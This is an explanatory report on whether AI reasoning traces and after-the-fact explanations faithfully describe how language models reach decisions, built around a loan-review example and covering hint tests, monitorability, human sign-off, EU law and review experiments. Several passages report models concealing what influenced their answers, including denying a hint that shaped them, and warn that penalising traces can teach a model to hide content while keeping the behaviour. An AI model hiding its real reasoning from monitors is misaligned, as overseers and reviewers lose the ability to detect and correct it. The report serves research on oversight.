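The AI's accuracy mainly determines whether extra agreement does good or harm, but feedback could change how much people agree. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer every time, while the car buyers never did. Feedback might teach people to ignore a polished argument from a poor system, or to give it more weight if the system does well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a helpful track record made the language model more persuasive, but not human persuaders. An experiment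 would have to randomise both feedback and reasons to show how much feedback matters.

None of the four experiments in the table selected borderline cases. The logic questions least resemble borderline cases, because each has one right answer and any argument for a wrong answer contains a flaw. A loan officer reading a paragraph about the applicant at 61 may find every sentence true and still not know whether to approve. The subjective rejections at MIT Solve were closer to her situation, and written reasons raised acceptance there by nearly 12 percentage points.

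## AI systems that describe their own reasoning

A paragraph of reasons under a recommendation reads like a record of how the system decided. Whether it could be one depends on when a model wrote it and what the model had to work from. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring software with a language model, which recommends approving the applicant just above the cutoff. The loan officer might then see any of four texts:

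- a *reasoning trace*, which the model generated before its recommendation and which may run to pages of false starts and repeated checks
- a summary of the trace, often written by a second model
- an explanation written afterwards, when a model receives the file and the recommendation and produces reasons for it
- a general account of how the model works, such as "I consider income, debts and payment history, and I ignore the applicant's sex"

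The general account is a method description, and the other texts are case explanations. Only the trace can have contributed to the recommendation, because the model wrote it before making the recommendation. But users of the leading companies' products rarely see the trace. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries instead. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that one reason for keeping traces private is that competitors could train their own models on them.

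### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace):

- *Causal relevance*: each stated step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the result.
- *Causal dependence*: the decision really rests on the stated reasoning, and the model didn't settle it in some other way.
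- *Completeness*: the explanation leaves out no important cause, though it needn't describe every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues admit that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. For a reviewer's purposes, it is better to drop the soundness requirement. If the model refused a loan because it misread a payslip, the reviewer needs a trace that shows the misreading.

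A plausible explanation is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it describes how the system reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text they had read helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5 per cent of the traces from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answers, and for 83 per cent of the explanations written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3. V3 was given only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

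Some researchers also assume that reasoning traces show how a model really works. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used such traces, and 217 of them built a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

### Influences that traces leave out

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their reasoning traces never mentioned the pattern and contained arguments for whatever answer the model gave.

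Most later tests plant a hint. In a typical version, described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the percentage of switched answers whose traces do so. If 40 answers switch and 10 of their traces acknowledge the hint's influence, the score is 25 per cent.

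Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly that when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. DeepSeek R1 scored about 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had affected its answer. Chua and Evans, in another 2025 study, found that R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3, which is not trained to reason at length, 7 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chua and Evans used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, which may explain why R1 did better in their study.

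These scores measure only part of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that the tests may overstate the problem. They add that a high score also proves little, because a trace that mentions the hint may still misreport everything else. But a planted hint reasonably resembles the influences a reviewer should worry about most, such as a note in the file that shouldn't affect the loan decision.

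#### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tracing the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that when the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

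Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Barez and colleagues count this as an unfaithful trace, but the model produced no trace before answering and wrote its explanation afterwards. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have helped to produce the answer.

Anthropic's other examples do concern traces. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signs that it had worked out the square root of 64, as described in its trace. When it needed the cosine of a large number, they found no internal sign of the calculation described in its trace. Given the hint that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards and chose the cosine that would lead to that answer. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what happens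 inside a model, so they could have missed a real calculation, but the backwards working is hard to explain if the model did one.

#### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still don't mention everything that influences their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced 12 models with publicly available weights. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. A reviewer who sees only the answer would therefore often miss hint-related words in the trace, though such words aren't necessarily an acknowledgement that the hint mattered.

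Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter test. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of which answer the user would prefer. They checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model's traces recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a document that a software tool had fetched than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Warning the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by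 chance, leaving no decision to record, but this wouldn't easily explain why the same words had such different effects in different places.

A lender's model would get most of its information from documents. If the file contains an email from a branch manager who is short of his lending target, the email could affect the recommendation without the trace showing that it did.

The newest commercial models may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability means how well an observer can detect bad behaviour by reading the trace. OpenAI also said that the model can do many more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its past models, though it said the traces remained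 legible and informative. These statements don't measure faithfulness, but a model that can work without a trace depends less on the trace for its actual reasoning.

Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its trace, it may learn to hide the content and keep the behaviour. For example, a lender that trained its model never to mention an applicant's sex might get the same refusals, with no mention of sex in the traces.

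### When the written steps matter

The case for taking reasoning traces seriously is strongest for hard problems. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model can't solve some problems without writing intermediate steps, which would make the trace part of the calculation. They accept that faithfulness may therefore vary from task to task.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured which steps in a reasoning trace affect the final answer. They stopped small models at each step, had them finish the problem 50 times from there and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that proportion. In one geometry problem, a step suggesting an error in "the problem setup" didn't change it, while a similar step suggesting an error in the position of one point raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.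 Nearly every trace for the hardest competition problems had at least one important step, while easier problems had fewer. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, were only partly successful. Du and colleagues didn't test people, but a loan officer who skims a trace for the sentence that decided the case may well pick the wrong one.

Deciding whether to approve a loan is closer to an easy problem in this sense. A capable model could decide on a two-page file before writing anything, and its reasoning trace might then only argue for that decision.

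*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a model's answers tended to be less faithful to its stated reasoning when it was less certain of them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If models are also less certain about borderline decisions, their stated reasoning may be least reliable there. The study found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so unfaithfulness alone isn't a reason to reject a decision.

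### The exam experiment in full

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of how these texts affect approval. They compared five conditions, with about 25 people in each: the answer alone, one-sided reasons, reasons for and against, the full trace, and a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words. Participants judged the AI's answers to eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of which it had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set.

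Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided reasons raise acceptance of the AI's answers "regardless of their correctness". Their own figures allow a check. They report *recall*, the share of right answers that people accepted, and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right. With H and F as the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and equal numbers of each:

precision = H / (H + F), so F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

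For the answer alone, F is 60.9 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53.4 per cent. For the full trace, it is 76.0 × 0.421 / 0.579, or 55.3 per cent.

| | Approval rate | Right answers accepted | Precision | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 55.4% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
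| Reasons written afterwards | 66.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. In the paper's direct counts, which differ slightly from these figures, acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4 to 75.0 per cent with the trace, while acceptance of wrong answers went from 54.2 to 54.0. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was 0.57 with traces, slightly higher than with reasons for and against and three times as high as with the answer alone. These results don't fit the claim that traces persuade people regardless of correctness. A similar claim about the reasons written afterwards fits somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers was highest with those.

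The data also don't show that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgment is treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trace's effect runs from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 28 for right answers, and from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14 for wrong ones. This overstates the precision, because each person made eight judgments. The two effects differ by about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

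#### Reasons for and against

Palod and colleagues prefer the for-and-against format, which they describe as the only one that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. In their direct counts, however, summaries also did both, by smaller amounts. In a regression, people gave significantly more correct verdicts when they saw reasons for and against than when they saw the answer alone (p = 0.032). But in a simpler comparison in the same paper, the confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero. The share of correct verdicts was the same with the full trace as with the for-and-against format.

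It did lead people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided reasons did (p = 0.017), and one example suggests why. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed only mistakes somebody might make, such as getting −1 for a quantity that equals 1, and none that R1 had made. A careful reader could take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer was right. The case against a borderline loan would contain real objections whether or not the loan was sound, so the officer could learn less from its strength, but she would at least see the late payment.

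#### What people might learn from a trace

Traces may have helped people by being untidy. Participants accepted only 36 per cent of answers when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 87 per cent when they found it helpful. About 56 per cent of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45 per cent of those with helpful ones, as calculated from the published figures. A confusing trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and a short summary might remove that sign. However, participants rated the traces after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

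The layout also differed, with the trace and the summary above the AI's answer and the other texts below it. People who read the reasoning first may have begun to form their own view before they saw the answer.

### Other experiments with traces

A much larger study found no benefit from either traces or summaries. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people answer ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got five right. People who saw only the AI's answer got 6.18 right on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11, but trusted the AI more (3.83 against 3.61 on a five-point scale). Both groups used GPT-5, so comparing them is a fair test of the summary.

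People who saw a full trace got only 5.46 right, but this result is harder to interpret. GPT-5's traces are hidden, so the study used traces from a smaller model, and participants had to press a button to see its answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the smaller model's traces may have been harder to follow. The study also didn't count approvals of right and wrong answers separately.

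The result for summaries contrasts with that of Cohen and colleagues, whose students did far better on similar questions when they read the AI's reasons. That experiment had 20 students in each group, compared with nearly 190 here, so chance may have exaggerated its effect. The texts also differed, and a summary of a trace may skip the steps that those students could check.

The content of an AI's reasoning seems to matter more than its format. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking, people followed the AI's advice more when its reasoning was correct and when it expressed certainty, but the format of the reasoning made no significant difference. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) did find differences between formats. Its 50 participants read reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted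 errors. They preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms, and people trusted them with little wish to check. All the final answers they compared were correct, so the study measured how well people found bad steps, not whether they rejected bad decisions.

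*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) comes closer to the loan officer's situation. In its experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning raised their trust and led them to make less use of knowledge the AI lacked. A loan officer who has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close might similarly overlook this while reading three paragraphs about income.

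All of these experiments varied text about individual answers. None gave people a model's general description of itself and then counted how many decisions those people approved.

### Should a self-description count towards approval?

One could argue that reviewers should give these texts no weight at all:

1. A text supports a decision only if it is more likely to appear when the decision is right than when it is wrong.
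2. A language model can produce an equally convincing text in both cases.
3. The text is not a reliable record of what produced the decision.
4. Therefore, reading it should not make a reviewer any readier to approve.

The first premise follows from the rule for updating on evidence:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of this text if the decision is right / chance of this text if it is wrong)

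If the two chances are equal, the odds don't change. The evidence on hints supports the third premise well. The second premise is the weak one, because it is true only of readers who don't check anything.

In the addition example, the model's account of carrying the 1 is false as a description of how it got 95, but anyone can follow the steps (6 plus 9 is 15, and 3 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 9) and confirm that 95 is right. A valid calculation supports its result no matter who wrote it or when, and any calculation ending in 96 would have to contain a mistake. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar defence in medicine, where a model might reach a diagnosis by copying a similar case and then justify it from the textbook, but a doctor can still check the textbook reasoning against the patient. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations may lead to too much trust and hide a fault that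 will cause errors elsewhere.

Both points are right because they concern different uses of the text. The doctor can check the steps to assess this diagnosis, but the copied case shows that she can't rely on the account of the method to predict how the system will treat the next patient. Similarly, a loan officer who reads "she has a second mortgage, taken out last month" can check the file. If the mortgage is there, it counts against the loan even if it had no effect on the model's recommendation. But the officer can't use the file to confirm statements like "I gave little weight to the late payment" or "I did not consider the applicant's sex".

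An officer who finds a false step in a system's explanation has lost one reason to approve the decision, but she hasn't shown that the decision is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and silently correct it later, for example by working out the long side of a triangle as 16 and then using the correct value of 13.

#### Silence and disclosure

A reviewer should sometimes give weight even to the part of a trace that she can't check. Suppose an applicant's sex improperly influences one recommendation in ten, and the trace mentions it in 25 per cent of those cases, about the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. Suppose the trace also wrongly mentions sex as an influence in 1 per cent of the other cases. If a trace mentions sex, the chance that it played a part rises from 10 to 74 per cent, so the officer should investigate. If a trace doesn't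 mention it, the chance falls only to 8 per cent, which should give her almost no reassurance. The calculation assumes that false disclosures are rare, but the hint tests don't measure how often they occur.

Reasoning traces can be useful for monitoring even if they don't faithfully describe how a system reached its decisions. Someone who checks thousands of traces for misconduct benefits if even some of them contain signs of it, but a clean trace gives very little assurance to someone deciding whether to approve a single loan.

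#### A double standard?

A loan officer who reads a colleague's account of a careful review still has to check the payslips before approving the loan, and she should treat a model's account the same way. People also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on a hunch, but Barez and colleagues argue for demanding more of models because we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, training can teach a model to hide what drives it, and researchers may look inside a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The last point is of little practical use to a loan officer, since the methods are slow and she has no access to them.

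Looking at the payslips may not be enough on a borderline loan. The language model's paragraph about the applicant at 61 ends with "on balance the application meets the standard for approval", which is the decision the officer has been asked to make.

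## What a human sign-off shows, and how to test it

When the officer approves the loan at 61, the lender can record that a human being accepted the decision. People often treat such a record as a sign that the decision is a good one, on the basis of an argument like this:

1. The reviewer receives an explanation of the decision.
2. She understands it.
3. She judges the decision on its merits.
4. She is able to refuse.
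5. Therefore, her approval is evidence that the decision is sound.

All four premises are easier to satisfy in clear cases than in borderline ones.

The first can fail because nobody sends the case to a reviewer, since organisations often refer only decisions where the system's confidence seems low. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy hardly varied (68.2 to 70.3 per cent), but a rule that referred every answer with a score below 0.99 would have sent a person 0.9 per cent of the answers under one configuration and 41.0 per cent under another. Some of that gap may come from how the software extracted the scores, since in some configurations it could read the score before the model had reached its answer. An official who received the 0.9 per cent would have had no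 way of knowing about the additional answers that the other configuration would have referred. Even when a case reaches a reviewer, the text under it may not be a faithful explanation.

The second premise can fail even when the text is simple. An officer may follow every step of the formula behind an applicant's score without learning how often applicants with that score repay, which is what she most needs to know near the cutoff.

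The third is the most vulnerable, because the merits don't settle a borderline case, and the wording of the explanation or the officer's tiredness may decide it instead. Judging on the merits also takes effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and finds 60 per cent of mistakes. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, the lender pays for about five and a half hours of checking per mistake found. If it is wrong once in 200, the lender pays for about 56 hours. Mistakes are more common among borderline cases, so checking those cases finds more of them per hour, but the officer has to know which cases are borderline.

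The fourth premise concerns how easy it is to refuse, as well as the formal authority to do so. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, an officer who has found a second mortgage will write that down, but one who merely thinks the case is a little too weak has nothing to cite. The Spanish foundation's developers suspected that something like this had led two reviewers to confirm a mistaken removal.

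Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the reviewer is also less likely to approve an unsound decision than a sound one. Suppose 55 per cent of the lender's borderline recommendations are right, and officers approve 70 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. An approved recommendation is then right 68 per cent of the time. If a new explanation raises those approval rates to 80 and 50 per cent, the lender gets more approvals, but an approved recommendation is right only 66 per cent of the time. If officers can barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and approve 60 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, their approval is much weaker evidence than most people would expect, since it raises the chance that a recommendation is right only from 55 to just under 60 per cent.

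### Catching errors and taking responsibility

Organisations also want a signature so that somebody answers for the decision. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable in a way that an algorithm can't. An arrangement can provide accountability without catching errors, and vice versa. A manager who sets the cutoff at 60 and accepts responsibility for every loan above it has caught no errors in individual files. An anonymous panel that rechecks a sample of files may catch many, but its members don't answer for any particular loan.

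Sign-off works as an error check only if reviewers reject enough wrong decisions to make up for the right ones they block. Organisations often assume that reviewers do this rather than checking. Yorke cites Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight frequently rely on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do.

Some borderline decisions have no error to catch. When two competent officers would interpret a rule differently, the lender needs someone to make a choice and take responsibility for it. Sign-off may be entirely appropriate here, but sway then does a different kind of harm by obscuring who is responsible. Suppose a new paragraph of reasons raises approval of such cases from 50 to 60 per cent without giving officers any good reason to approve more. One in six of the approvals now depends on the paragraph, but officers have signed all of them. The people who chose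 the text should share responsibility for the increase.

It is also unfair to blame a reviewer for a mistake she had no reasonable chance of noticing. If the lender gives its officers two minutes per file and a paragraph ending with the statement that the applicant meets the standard, whoever designed the procedure bears most of the responsibility.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its strictest duties for permitted systems concern those it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its human overseers to:

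- understand its relevant capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it.

These abilities correspond roughly to the premises about understanding, judging and refusing. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a method description. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account, and a lender might explain the system's limitations better with performance information than with a sentence about statistical models. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act intends oversight particularly for risks that persist after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data governance, transparency and accuracy. One of those other requirements calls for an account of the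 system's general logic, but in technical documentation meant for regulators.

Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on EUR-Lex postponed it in July. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A lender that installs its scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply.

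The same law weakened a duty relevant to whether reviewers understand what they read. Organisations once had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support its development.

The Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected, not to the reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role is closer to describing the lender's procedure than the model's method. The July law didn't postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems,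 and the rules for classifying those don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use it before then.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. A lender whose officers nearly always follow the score therefore can't safely assume that their signatures put its loans outside Article 22.

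The GDPR also comes closest to requiring a method description. Where a decision falls under Article 22, people can ask for meaningful information about "the logic involved". In an opinion quoted by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the court's Advocate General Pikamäe interpreted this as covering both "the method used to calculate" the output and the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court held, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a complicated formula alone isn't enough. But these explanations too are for the applicant, so a lender could fully meet the court's requirements without telling its own officers anything.

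Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. The exemption treats a clinician who can see that basis as a safeguard, which is also the argument for human sign-off. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding 2022 guidance recommended that developers provide a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition in the statute is the same.

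### A test an organisation can run

None of these rules tells an organisation how to find out whether its method description changes what reviewers approve. An organisation with enough reviewers can find out by experiment:

1. Collect borderline cases that the organisation has already decided, and remove the final decisions and any later outcomes.
2. Save the system's original outputs and show every reviewer the same ones.
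3. Give every reviewer the same performance information for cases of this kind.
4. Randomly assign reviewers to see the method description or not.
5. Compare the approval rates of the two groups.

The test should use cases that individual reviewers are unsure about. The organisation can find these by running a small pilot that asks reviewers how confident they are, but it should use different reviewers for the main test. No reviewer should get a file she has handled before.

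Saving the outputs matters because rerunning a language model can change them. Yorke ran one configuration five times with identical settings, and 5.4 per cent of the questions changed topic at least once. If the outputs changed between the two groups, the organisation would be comparing reviewers who had seen slightly different decisions.

The result is easier to interpret if a third group reads the same facts about the system in different words. For example, one text might call the lender's software "a statistical model trained on 40,000 past loans", and the other might say that it "learned from the experience of 40,000 past borrowers". Both give an officer the same information about the applicant, so if one leads to noticeably more approvals, the wording has swayed the officers. The organisation can establish this without knowing which loans it should have made.

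#### How many reviews

If p and q are the approval rates without and with the description, and m is their average, the number of reviews needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.8416 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, counting changes in either direction. The 0.8416 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as supposed, at 80 per cent. The formula gives 388 reviews per group for a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and 1,565 for a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed.

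These figures assume that every review is independent, as if each came from a different person. If one officer reviews 20 files, they aren't independent, because a lenient officer will tend to be lenient throughout. Chance may put more lenient officers in one group, and further files from the same people won't correct that. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by:

1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of reviews per person, and r is how much more alike one person's verdicts are than verdicts from different people, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). The table gives the number of reviews and officers each group needs if every officer reviews 20 files.

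| Rise in approval | Independent reviews | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 388 | 757 (38 officers) | 1,126 (57 officers) |
| 50% to 55% | 1,565 | 3,052 (153 officers) | 4,539 (227 officers) |

An organisation can reduce these numbers by having all the officers review some files before any of them sees a description, then comparing how much each officer's approval rate changes. This removes most of the difference between lenient and strict officers. The order can't be reversed, because an officer who has read how the model works won't forget it. If the whole test uses only 25 files, a few unusual applications could produce the result, so it is better to use a few hundred and give each file to both groups.

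Many organisations will still have too few reviewers. A lender with 30 officers could detect only a large effect, and might be wrongly reassured by a null result. With 388 independent reviews in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way, so a finding of no change would still be compatible with a rise of five points. The software vendor is often better placed to run the test, because it can combine reviewers from many customers.

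The test shows whether approval changed and, with the third group, can show whether the description swayed reviewers. Testing whether the description also helps reviewers catch mistakes requires more reviews, including cases with known faults, such as a payslip that the system misread. To show that the description raises approval of right decisions by ten percentage points more than approval of wrong ones, the organisation would need roughly 1,570 independent reviews per group, half of them of wrong decisions. That is about four times as many as it needs to detect a ten-point change in overall approval.

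Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual. The lender could avoid this by mixing the old files into ordinary work, but it should then tell staff in advance that it sometimes does so, and make sure nobody acts on the test verdicts.

### Changing the procedure instead of the text

If a description sways reviewers, the organisation could rewrite it, but it would have to test the new version too, since that may also sway them. It could instead change what reviewers do before they read the description.

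#### Judging first

If an officer records her own verdict before seeing the recommendation, the text that comes with it can't have swayed that verdict. The apartment experiments give some support for this order, since seeing the model's rule did no significant harm in the experiment where participants priced every apartment first. But the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

People who judge first become attached to their answer. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer differed from the AI's usually kept their own, even when the AI was right. Judging first also means reading every file properly, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A lender can limit these drawbacks by requiring a first judgment only for a narrow range of scores, such as 58 to 62.

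An easier version shows the recommendation from the start but withholds the reasons until the officer has given a provisional verdict. At MIT Solve, this would at least have recorded what each screener thought before reading the written reasons. The organisation could then count how many verdicts changed after people read the reasons, and in which direction. If nearly all the changes are towards the AI's recommendation, and few officers can name a fact they had missed, the reasons are probably swaying them. There is little evidence that this order improves decisions. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students saw the explanation last, and it made them more confident but no more accurate.

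#### Slowing reviewers down

Some designs force people to stop and think, such as by making them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A loan officer who dislikes a forced delay may not use it to think about the application.

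Extra time helps only if people spend it on the case. Spillner and colleagues' participants took much longer to answer when they had a written explanation, but those with no experience of AI were still poor at telling when the AI was wrong. Requiring the officer to enter the applicant's debts from the original documents would be a better use of a minute than a countdown, although that too needs testing. One extra minute on each of 60 files adds an hour a day, so it makes sense to reserve the delay for borderline files.

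#### Reporting known failures

Statements about where a system often goes wrong are easy to produce once the organisation has the data. They helped people with one pair of woodpeckers, though not with hotel reviews. Bastani and Cachon's work gives another reason to use them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one equally reliable at everything, because reviewers can concentrate on the weak spots. To report such weaknesses, a lender has to know how often its borderline recommendations were right, which is difficult for refusals. A rule that is open to interpretation may have no failure rate to report.

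#### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose a larger change, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's recommendation or explanation before judging, so these can't sway their decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

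If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of the procedure is:

accuracy = h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 − h)

Here h is the accuracy of each person and a is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover cases where the second person correctly breaks a tie. If h and a are both 80 per cent, the procedure is right 89.6 per cent of the time and needs the second person in 32 per cent of cases. On harder cases, where both are 60 per cent, the figures are 64.8 per cent right and 48 per cent needing the second person. So for each extra correct decision, the lender would pay for about three reviews by the second person on the easier cases and ten on the harder ones.

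Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They took the answers people had given without help and worked out what every possible pair would have decided together with the AI. The procedure was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. Against advice with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance.

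When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, but when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. A second person who judges alone often makes the same mistake as the AI, whereas people who already had the right answer usually kept it when the AI disagreed. The tree was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. If the same differences held for borderline decisions on which the AI was right 55 per cent of the time, the gain would be 0.55 × 10.4 − 0.45 × 11.9, or about 0.4 points. An organisation that introduced human review mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might be worse off with the tree.

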